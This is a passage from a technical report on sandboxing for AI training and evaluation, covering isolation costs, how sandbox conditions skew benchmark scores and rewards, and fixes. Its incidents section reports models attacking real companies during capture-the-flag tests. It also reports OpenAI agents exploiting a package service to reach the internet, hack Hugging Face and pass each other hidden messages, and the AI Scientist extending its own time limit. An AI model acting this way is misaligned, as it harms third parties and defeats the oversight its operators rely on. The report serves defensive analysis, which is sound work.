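MicroVMs need more resources than containers. DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs stably on one machine. Huang and colleagues don't present these numbers as limits, and the two kinds of sandbox had different workloads, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to the difference. One machine can run so many because about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they request.

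MicroVMs use extra memory partly because the host and each guest may keep separate copies of the same image data. DeepSeek reduced this duplication by letting guests read image data directly from one copy on the host. In a test with a real training workload, this cut peak memory use by 40.2%, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. A separate method finds file data that a guest no longer uses and returns the memory to the host. It barely changed peak memory use but reduced memory use over the whole test by 21.2%.

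### How much of the delay reaches training

Amazon's training is asynchronous, so the learner updates the model with finished groups of rollouts while others are still running. A rollout that starts ten seconds late delays the learner only if the learner has to wait for it.

In three of the four October campaigns, the learner spent 65 to 78% of its time waiting for training data. To find the cause, Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learner steps from one of these campaigns and three controlled experiments. For each wait, they identified the rollout that ended it and recorded what that rollout had been doing while the learner waited.

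| What the rollout was doing | Share of total learner time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a rollout sandbox | At most 0.9% |
| Waiting for a new grading sandbox | 4.5–6.8% |
| Waiting for a grading sandbox with a large warm pool | 1–2% |
| Waiting for a grading sandbox with a small warm pool | 13.3% |
| Running one set of tests | 8–11% |
| Running up to two sets of tests | 38% |

Most of the remaining wait came from other parts of the rollout. Grading sandboxes probably matter more than rollout sandboxes because a rollout needs its grading sandbox near the end, when the learner may already be waiting for the result. The rollout's first sandbox usually starts long before that.

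These shares don't predict how much faster training would become if a delay disappeared, because the learner might then have to wait for a different rollout. But a quicker start also frees a worker sooner, which could help in ways the method doesn't capture.

Warm pools are the most direct way to hide creation time, and Graviet and colleagues recommend them. Yan and colleagues tested a warm pool in three pairs of training runs, using it only for grading. The pool had a sandbox ready for 93 to 96% of gradings and cut the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds. It also required 2.46 times as many reserved processor-hours, mostly for sandboxes that sat unused.

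The warm pool may have helped a little, but the experiment was too small to show it. Runs with the pool reached their 24th step 9.4% sooner, which overstates the benefit because, in two of the three pairs, most of the gain came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than the pool could have saved. Over the remaining steps, the pool saved an average of 8.7 seconds per step, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds saved to 21.0 seconds lost. A typical step took about 161 seconds, and an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a change of about 39 seconds or more.

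A pool that is too small can even slow training down. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues limited the pool to 32 sandboxes and replaced used ones slowly. About half of the gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, typically for 38.6 seconds, which explains the 13.3% in the table. Sandman now creates sandboxes on demand by default. If operators still want a pool, simulations suggest that removing unused sandboxes after 5 minutes instead of 35 would halve the idle time and still serve about 95% of requests immediately.

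Sandboxes are also cheap compared with the graphics processors that run the model. At Amazon's list prices, a graphics processor in these runs cost about $20 an hour. A sandbox with two processors and 8 GiB of memory cost 10 to 20 cents an hour, depending on whether the machine's price is divided by processors or by memory. Each hour on a graphics processor required 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours. Allowing for repeated tests and evaluation, Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors. If a stronger boundary doubled the hardware needed per sandbox, it would add another 1.7 to 4.0%.

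The estimate is based on the older trainer. The current one keeps rollout sandboxes longer, so its share may be somewhat higher.

Isolation adds proportionally much more time to short programs. OpenAI's example run of HumanEval executed 32,800 programs in about 16 minutes. Creating a separate Sandman container for each program, at 2.18 seconds each, would take about 20 hours of worker time before any code ran. At CubeSandbox's 0.08 seconds, it would take 44 minutes. DeepSeek avoids this delay by running short, independent programs in existing containers. The platform tries to clean up after each program, but it can't guarantee a clean environment as a new container would.

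## Does the isolation layer change scores and rewards?

Isolation can make scores and rewards less accurate as well as slower to compute. A test only shows whether a program works in a particular environment, and the sandbox is part of that environment, so correct code can fail because of the sandbox.

Sometimes the sandbox lacks something the code needs. Under gVisor, 16 of Syncthing's tests failed because one system call was missing. A test that downloads a file fails if a firewall blocks the site, and the kernel kills a test that needs 10 GiB of memory in a sandbox limited to 8 GiB.

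Correct code can also fail because its tests run out of time. In one of Amazon's grading set-ups, the trainer didn't send a time limit, so Sandman's helper program used its default of 300 seconds and cut some test runs short. Patches known to be correct failed, then passed again when Yan and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds. A slow disk can also push a long test run over its limit.

The user account affects test results because root can read files whatever their permissions, so a test that checks for a "permission denied" error will fail as root. Under the SWE-bench settings that Epoch AI reproduces, the harness runs the tests for older versions of matplotlib, a plotting library, as an ordinary user. A test that compares local dates may also pass in one time zone and fail in another.

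### Grading 500 correct patches

To find out how common such failures are, Yan and colleagues graded SWE-bench Verified's reference patches, which are the developers' fixes for its 500 tasks. They varied eight conditions: the processor quota, the number of cores, the memory limit, shared memory, network access, the user account, the time zone and Python's hash seed, which affects the order in which Python goes through some collections.

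With two settings for each condition, there are 256 possible combinations. Yan and colleagues tested 16, chosen to separate the effect of each condition from the effect of any pair of conditions. They graded every patch twice in each combination, for a total of 16,000 gradings, and checked the logs by hand whenever a verdict changed.

The verdict stayed the same for 481 tasks and depended on the conditions for 15. Eleven of those 15 failed when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, and the other four depended on the processor limits. Of the remaining four tasks, two always failed because of problems with their images, and two had unreliable tests.

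No SWE-bench Verified verdict depended on the memory limit, but other collections are more demanding. Yan and colleagues also checked 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks and found 115 (4.8%) whose verdicts depended on the conditions. Another 22 tasks, from the data-processing library Modin, ran out of memory at Sandman's usual 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB.

These counts probably understate the problem for agents, because grading a finished patch only involves running the tests. An agent also has to explore the project, install tools and try out ideas, and the sandbox can interfere with any of these.

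### Compared with the gaps between models

The 15 tasks make up 3% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 11 that need the network make up 2.2%. The gaps between leading models are often smaller. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which runs most models with the same simple agent software, gave these scores on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Score | Tasks behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | – |
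| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | 7 |

The top seven models scored within two percentage points of each other. If the 11 network-dependent tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 97.8%.

The ranking may still be right, because a blocked network would lower the scores of all these models by similar amounts if they ran under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different set-ups can be misleading, for example when each developer tests its own model.

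Some developers leave out tasks that don't work in their sandboxes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI blocks network access to prevent cheating and uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 didn't run reliably. Leaving those out could change a score by up to 3.2 points, but the real effect is probably much smaller. GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard, for instance, would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%.

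Scores also vary by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and two kinds of agent software. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct the score if a firewall makes the same 11 tasks fail every time.

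### How a memory limit changes a benchmark

In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Gian Segato describes a more direct test of whether resource limits affect agents' scores. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processor time and memory for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount of memory it guarantees and the limit at which the kernel kills a program. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. Sandman's sandboxes have no room for a spike either. The sandbox provider behind the official leaderboard, however, let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

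Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the model, agent software and tasks the same.

| Resources allowed | Attempts with infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the resources prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. When resources were raised further, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra resources let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

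In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the sandbox runs out of memory before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics with Python's standard library, which works whether the limit is tight or loose. The memory limit therefore partly determines which AI model appears better at the task.

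The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Other Anthropic models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but the company hasn't rigorously tested models from other developers. Segato recommends treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

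### Rebuilt images

Two evaluators with identical limits can still run different software if they build the task images from the same recipe at different times. Epoch AI ran into this problem in 2025 while preparing its public collection of SWE-bench images. The recipe for one Django task requires version 3.3.2 or later of the asgiref library, so the installed version depends on what is available on the day of the build. Downloads can also disappear, and Epoch AI could not build four of the 2,294 images.

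Epoch AI didn't measure how much rebuilding changes scores. To avoid such changes, it published finished images that anyone can download and pin by digest.

### How a wrong verdict affects training

On a benchmark, a wrong verdict changes a number. In training it changes the model, and the damage depends on which attempts fail.

If a blocked download makes all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, computing time is wasted but the model doesn't learn anything false. It is worse if the sandbox blocks only one of several valid approaches, because the model can then learn to avoid that approach.

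GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes the attempt's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose that four of eight attempts at the Bayesian network task would be correct with enough memory, two using large packages and two using only the standard library. The other four are wrong. A tight memory limit changes their training scores as follows:

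| Attempts | Enough memory | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, standard library | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, large packages | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Under the tight memory limit, training discourages the package-based solutions exactly as much as the wrong ones. Over many groups, the model would learn to avoid an approach that works. This could be useful if users run the model's code with equally little memory, but otherwise the model has adapted to a peculiarity of the training system.

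Research on faulty reward checkers suggests that consistent errors are more harmful than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that, unlike random noise, errors that always affect outputs with a certain property can slow training, stop its progress early or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes models that learned to work around checkers that rejected correct answers. One model began answering in Chinese when its checker rejected answers in English. A sandbox memory limit that always rejects one kind of solution is the same kind of error, though these results don't come from tests of sandboxes.

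None of Amazon's October runs trained on the 15 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose verdicts depended on the conditions.

### Six pairs of training runs

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a more careful grading system would produce a better model. They trained six pairs of models for 150 steps each. In each pair, one run used the original grading system and the other used a new version that checked the training tasks in advance, reused grading sandboxes from a pool, and required authentication for commands sent to those sandboxes.

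Afterwards, every model made eight attempts at each of 112 tasks it hadn't trained on. Yan and colleagues graded all the attempts in fresh sandboxes, so the two versions had the same final test.

| Pair | Original grading | Changed grading | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.25 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 47.2% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.12 |
| 4 | 48.1% | 44.9% | −3.24 |
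| 5 | 47.7% | 45.3% | −2.34 |
| 6 | 47.3% | 45.3% | −2.01 |
| Average | 48.4% | 46.1% | −2.33 |

The changed system scored 2.33 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 4.22 points lower). The evidence is fairly weak, though. With only the first five pairs, the interval included zero. A second test, which measures how often chance alone would produce differences this consistent, gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can give with five unequal pairs.

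Even if the difference is real, the experiment can't show which change caused it. The advance check removed three of the 89 training tasks, so the two groups of models learned from different data. Those three tasks had supplied 2.5% of the graded attempts in the original runs. The small sandbox pool also delayed many gradings, and delays can change which attempts reach the learner first. Incorrect verdicts from reused sandboxes seem a less likely cause, because Yan and colleagues repeated each of those gradings in a fresh sandbox and found only a few disagreements, all involving unreliable tests.

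To separate the causes, they would have needed further runs that changed one thing at a time.

### Declaring and checking the conditions

Evaluators can make scores easier to compare by stating their test conditions. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, reports that each sandbox had 2 processors and 8 GB of memory for most benchmarks, but 32 processors and 48 GB for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It reports the average of four runs. Segato recommends stating both the guaranteed resources and the limit, and setting them close enough together that the score is about the same at either value.

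A sandbox's actual conditions may differ from the declared ones, so before each grading Sandman runs a probe inside the sandbox that checks the network, processor and memory limits, user, time limit, hash seed and time zone. In 7,514 recorded checks, it found 116 mismatches between the declared and actual memory limits, with one at 8 GiB and the other at 16 GiB. Yan and colleagues also declared a wrong time limit and hash seed for 240 sandboxes, and the probe rejected all of them. The probe can't verify settings that are undeclared or that it can't read.

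Sandman also checks every task before training. The reference patch has to pass twice and an empty patch has to fail twice, under the same conditions as the training job. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or 30 to 70 sandbox-hours for all of SWE-bench Verified. Running the reference patch exposes tests that the sandbox breaks. For example, one documentation task failed without network access, so the check removed it.

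The empty patch showed that two SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that pass without a fix. Amazon had used both tasks in its largest October campaign. Yan and colleagues applied stricter tests to the attempts that had passed these tasks and found that 19 to 23% were wrong. These wrong attempts made up less than 0.4% of all verdicts in the campaign.

An operator can sometimes keep a task that needs the network. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends replacing the outside service with a controlled substitute, or recording its version and responses. For example, a test that contacts a public website could use a local copy instead.

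The advance check tries only one correct solution, so a task whose reference patch uses little memory can pass even if the memory limit would reject another valid solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a remedy for a similar problem in mathematics, using a small language model to recheck answers that a simple rule has rejected. For code, an operator could rerun a sample of failed patches with looser limits and see whether any pass.

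### Separating infrastructure failures from wrong answers

A training system also needs a third outcome besides pass and fail, for attempts where the infrastructure broke down. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes an evaluation system that records infrastructure errors separately from the test result. Sandman reruns the grading when it detects such an error, and replaces the attempt if it still gets no verdict. *LEGO-RL* describes a system that keeps these attempts in the batch but gives them zero weight, so they don't affect the model. Attempts the agent failed to finish still count.

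Running out of memory is hard to classify, because the cause may be a limit that is too tight or a program that adds to a list forever. Scoring every such case as zero may teach the model to avoid valid approaches, but if the operator excludes them all, the model never learns to avoid wasting memory. Rerunning the attempt with more memory can help distinguish the two causes, since a list that grows forever will exhaust any limit.

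## What has gone wrong in practice, and how can a boundary be tested?

A gap in a sandbox's boundary can harm people outside the training or the test. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into other organizations' systems. Most recorded failures are more mundane. Yan and colleagues list 41 operational cases from Amazon, many of them faults such as an overloaded service or an expired image, and don't claim the list is complete.

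### Ordinary accidents

In one of Amazon's cases, an evaluation requested new sandboxes without a rate limit. Every container request on that cluster passes through an admission webhook, a service that checks the request before Kubernetes accepts it. Amazon was running only one copy of this service, with 384 MiB of memory. The burst of requests disrupted it, which also delayed other jobs on the cluster.

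The missing safeguard was a limit on how fast a job could create sandboxes. No generated program had misbehaved, and the containers' boundaries were intact. Amazon added the limit and now runs three larger copies of the webhook service on separate machines. A later test created 38,377 sandboxes without an error at this stage, but the load was different, so the test doesn't prove that the changes prevented the errors. The limit applies to each job separately, so several jobs that start together could still overload the service.

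Sakana AI described similar accidents in its 2024 paper on the AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. One experiment script kept relaunching itself, and the processes multiplied until someone intervened. Another saved a copy of its model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The system had very little sandboxing, and Sakana recommended running it in a container with restricted internet access and a storage limit.

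Those two were plain bugs, but the AI Scientist also overreached in a small way. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It could try this because the limit was in code it was allowed to edit.

IT Brief reports a near miss at OpenAI. A model found many stuck processes and hanging commands, and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its pod. The command timed out and did not run. This looks like a clumsy attempt to clean up. In a sandbox with its own process namespace, the command would have killed only the model's own processes.

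### Anthropic's evaluations with an open network

Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

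Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its production data | Recognized the company as real in all four runs and continued |
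| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran a malicious package it had published on PyPI, then more systems at one of the affected companies | Decided that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Not yet analysed in depth |

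The network had not been cut off, so none of the models had to break out of their environments to get outside access. Nobody had checked the network paths before the runs or monitored the logs live, and the two companies that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the attacks either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

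It is harder to say whether these incidents were accidents or overreach, and Anthropic changed its answer. The models had instructions to attack something, but not these companies. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed, and concluded that the models had also been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence.

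The later view is better supported. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, editing the text to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these percentages because a simulation may not predict behavior on the real internet.

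Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it made changes. Its new rules require a sandbox without internet access by default, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. A live monitor checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Prompts must now state network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" can be false.

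A network rule can't help when an evaluation needs the internet. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic plans to work out with each evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In OpenAI's case, the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to exploit software flaws to retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes couldn't reach the internet directly, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal package service that downloaded software from the internet for them.

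The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Separately, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

This was overreach, and no simple bug caused it. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Some agents that recognized Hugging Face was out of bounds refused to take part, but others carried on.

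The agents also used the package service as a message board to discuss their tasks, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. Deleting each sandbox after its run doesn't separate the runs if they can all write to a shared service that stays up, because the next agent can still read the notes left by the last one.

An agent left the first message on 12 May, during a reinforcement learning run, asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know how significant this was. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents took down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which deleted the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had regained their message board and internet access. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause.

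Two layers failed or were missing. The package service had its own internet connection, so a flaw in it could give internet access to every sandbox that used it. OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

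OpenAI has since added network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service can't by itself provide a route to the internet. It is also building more isolated sandboxes for model-generated code, and it now requires reasoning monitors on all tool-using training and evaluation with its more capable models. The plan in its technical report also includes regular automated security tests.

The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently and published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The account of the training runs in May and June, and of the final days before the alert, therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

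### Would a stronger runtime have helped?

| Case | Kind of harm | Would gVisor or a microVM have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's burst of requests | Plain accident | No. The job needed a limit on its rate of requests |
| The AI Scientist's runaway processes and storage | Plain accident | Not needed. Limits on processes and disk space would have been enough |
| OpenAI's near miss with stuck processes | Plain accident | Not needed. A container's process namespace would have confined the damage |
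| Anthropic's four incidents | A mistake in the set-up, then overreach | No. The network had to be closed |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Overreach | Probably not. The way out was a service that the sandboxes were allowed to use |

Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

OpenAI's case also shows a weakness in the internal package mirror, which otherwise seems a good compromise between an open network and none. A mirror keeps sandboxes off the internet only if nobody can make it forward other requests. A mirror with a fixed snapshot and no internet connection would have closed that route, but if the agents could write to it, they could still have left each other messages.

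A stronger runtime helps against a different kind of accident, such as the text search that crashed the kernel at DeepSeek. It may also matter more once the network is properly closed, because an agent that keeps looking for a way out could then try to escape through the kernel. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation, even though weak isolation didn't cause its incidents.

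### Testing from inside the sandbox

A single request to a public website from inside the sandbox would have revealed Anthropic's open network. SandboxEval, the suite of 51 checks by Rabin and colleagues, automates this kind of test and records the result of each attempt as accessed, denied or unknown.

Rabin and colleagues tried the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources, read-only data, and a network policy that blocks almost all traffic. They ran the information checks directly. To avoid causing the damage they were testing for, they mostly checked whether the program had permission to change files, and they used harmless substitutes for the most dangerous operations.

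| Group of checks | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|
| Exposed information | The program could read details of the processor, memory, disk and network, and all environment variables. It couldn't list other users or their processes |
| File manipulation | The program could write only to `/tmp` and `/proc` |
| Outside communication | Denied in all eight checks |
| Dangerous operations | Denied in all seven checks |

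The most useful finding was that the environment variables included keys, network addresses and other sensitive values, which led to a review of whether the container needed them. gVisor and the network policy were both working, but neither is designed to hide secrets that the operator has put in the sandbox.

When Rabin and colleagues ran the checks on an ordinary research laptop, every attempt to communicate externally, restart the machine or shut it down succeeded. This comparison makes the Dyff results more convincing. A request that fails in the sandbox may fail because the website is down, but if the same request works from an unprotected machine, the sandbox probably blocked it.

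The substitutes limit what the results can prove. For example, the suite recorded disk filling as denied, even though the program could write to `/tmp` and nobody tried to fill it. Only a real attempt to fill the disk, on a machine with nothing else on it, would show whether a storage limit works.

Each check is also a single direct attempt. The suite could have caught Anthropic's mistake, but it would probably have passed OpenAI's sandboxes, where direct requests to the internet failed but a permitted service provided a route out. To catch that, a tester would have to examine every service the sandbox can reach as if it were part of the boundary.

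### Six sandboxes with a misleading label

Amazon uses a Kubernetes label to mark sandboxes that should have no internet access. When Yan and colleagues checked training tasks, they found that all six sandboxes with this label could reach the internet.

A container label blocks nothing unless other software acts on it. Two of the four October campaigns had used a modified version of Sandman that installed the firewall rules. The version that created these six sandboxes applied the label without the rules. The fault seems to have affected only the check, because the 2,540 other sandboxes with the label had the rules.

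Sandman now refuses to apply the label unless it also installs the rules. Yan and colleagues confirmed the fix by testing name lookups and direct connections from inside a sandbox. Google's training example has the opposite gap, since its network policy depends on a label the template doesn't set. In both cases, someone reading the configuration could easily conclude the network was closed.

### Failing closed and failing open

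When a safeguard breaks, it fails closed if everything behind it stops, and fails open if the work continues without protection. The six sandboxes failed open because they started and ran normally without their firewall.

Sandman's outbound guard is meant to fail closed. Its set-up containers install the firewall rules before the generated code can run. If the set-up containers can't finish, Kubernetes doesn't start the container for that code, so the worker gets an error instead of an unprotected sandbox.

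Another part of the same system failed open during Amazon's six paired training runs. The new grading system was supposed to require a secret token for every command sent to a grading sandbox, and a shared pool supplied sandboxes with this protection. When the pool returned certain errors, the worker created its own sandbox without a token. This happened in 2,361 gradings, or 4.3% of the total. The fallback kept training going, as such fallbacks are meant to, but it also removed the protection when something else had already gone wrong.

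When a sandbox fails closed, a brief fault in the firewall set-up can delay thousands of rollouts. In training, the system also has to treat the resulting errors as infrastructure failures, not as wrong answers.

The same choice comes up when people respond to alerts. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

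### Repeating the tests

A boundary may have changed since it last passed a test, so Anthropic asks outside evaluators to verify the network before every evaluation of its unreleased models. It also asks them to test the sandbox with the model that will run in it. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt takes place under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a few attempts might not reveal a rare escape, so Anthropic recommends testing at length.

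Evaluators also have to confirm that each challenge has a solution within its permitted scope. Sandman makes a similar check before training, but here the check is also a safety measure, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards can find failures that the tests missed, but it can also miss some. After missing the fourth incident in its July search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

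Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. A firewall log records where a connection went regardless of what the model wrote.

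## Which isolation do large training systems choose, and why?

An operator who cuts off the network must still choose a runtime, and the large training systems with published designs differ widely in their choice. Amazon runs generated code in ordinary containers, Tencent uses gVisor, and Moonshot AI used Firecracker to train its latest model. DeepSeek and Reflection AI each use more than one type of isolation. Their engineers cite security among other reasons, and it is often not the main one.

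The table compares four of these systems. The figures for DeepSeek come from Huang and colleagues, those for Reflection AI from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, those for Amazon from Yan and colleagues, and those for Moonshot from CodeKK's *AgentENV*, which is a copy of the software's own description.

| Company | Workload | Scale | Boundary | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Coding, tool use, security, desktop and mobile tasks | About 380,000 sandboxes at once in one production unit | Containers inside virtual machines, microVMs, full virtual machines | No single kind of sandbox suits every task |
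| Reflection AI | Coding and other agent tasks | More than 20 clusters | gVisor, with Kata Containers for some tasks | Some tasks failed under gVisor |
| Amazon | Mainly coding | 11,858 sandboxes at once | runc containers | The alternatives fitted its cluster badly |
| Moonshot AI | Agent tasks for Kimi K3 | 1.5 million task images | Firecracker microVMs | Running many different environments at scale |

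### DeepSeek's four backends

DeepSeek has used its platform, DSec, to train and evaluate its models from V3.2 to V4.1. One job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and a production unit can create more than 5,000 per second. DSec has four backends, or ways of running generated code:

| Backend | Typical tasks | What confines the code |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | Competition-style problems, compiling, short GPU programs | A container that many programs use in turn |
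| Containers | Repairing software projects, general tool use | A container that shares its kernel with others |
| MicroVMs | Security exercises, operating a graphical desktop | Firecracker and a separate Linux kernel |
| Full virtual machines | Android, graphics, other complete operating systems | A virtual machine with its own operating system |

Whoever requests a sandbox must choose the backend. DeepSeek's Python library offers similar commands for all of them, but Huang and colleagues deliberately left the differences in start-up time, isolation and system features visible. Users can therefore run simple tasks with little overhead, but they can also send a risky task to a weakly isolated sandbox by mistake.

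Containers and microVMs account for most of the sandboxes and most of the resources. Coding tasks normally go to containers, and GPU programs go to the function-call backend. Several containers can share a GPU there, but a program whose speed is being measured gets a whole GPU, or a hardware partition of one, to itself so that other programs don't distort the measurement.

DeepSeek runs its containers inside large virtual machines, which Huang and colleagues describe as an additional security boundary, rather than directly on the physical machine. If generated code crashes the shared kernel, every container in that virtual machine stops, but the physical machine keeps running. In one test, ten virtual machines received 8,192 containers between them, so a single crash could still have ended several hundred attempts. DeepSeek also separates users so that one kernel fault affects fewer of them,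 and accepts that fewer sandboxes then fit on each machine.

The training software runs on separate GPU servers. These servers and the sandboxes are allowed to communicate only through a service that passes on requests, so a program that escaped from its container would not have an open network path to the training software.

Containers also help DeepSeek when demand exceeds its own capacity. Once its machines are more than 80% busy, it sends some container tasks to rented cloud virtual machines, where the tasks can use the same runtime. Firecracker would have needed nested virtualization there. In one production unit, 200 of these virtual machines take about 30% of the overflow at peak times.

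MicroVMs required a second storage design because Firecracker can't share the host's directories with a guest. In one week, the container backend used 11,266 different base images, while the microVM backend used two and kept the files for each task on separate disks. Moving an existing container task to a microVM may therefore take more than changing one setting.

### What no backend solved for DeepSeek

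DeepSeek used AppArmor to keep agents from finding answers in the platform's own files. AppArmor is a Linux security feature that can restrict which files and local communication channels a program uses, even if the program runs as root. Huang and colleagues warn that these controls don't provide general protection against destructive behavior such as triggering kernel bugs, so they complement a separate kernel rather than replace it.

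Sandboxes can also slow one another down without breaking any boundary. When background jobs used half of a machine's processing capacity, each step of a chess-playing program took 45.2% longer. A delay like this could make an agent with a fixed time limit per move lose a game. Lowering the background jobs' priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because programs on the same processor core still competed for its parts. When DeepSeek also stopped unrelated background jobs from sharing a core with the chess program, the slowdown fell to 17.3%.

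DeepSeek's cluster regularly interrupts training jobs to make better use of its graphics processors, which caused another problem. The program that controlled each agent used to run inside the training job, so an interruption destroyed it but not the sandbox. To recover, DeepSeek had to match the sandbox with a log of earlier commands and reuse their recorded results, because repeating a command could change the files a second time. From V4.1 onwards, the controlling program runs on DSec and waits for the training job to reconnect.

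DSec can free memory during such an interruption with either of its main backends. It freezes a container and moves its memory to disk, or saves a microVM as a snapshot and shuts it down. An operator who needs to pause long attempts can therefore use either containers or microVMs.

### Reflection AI adds a second runtime

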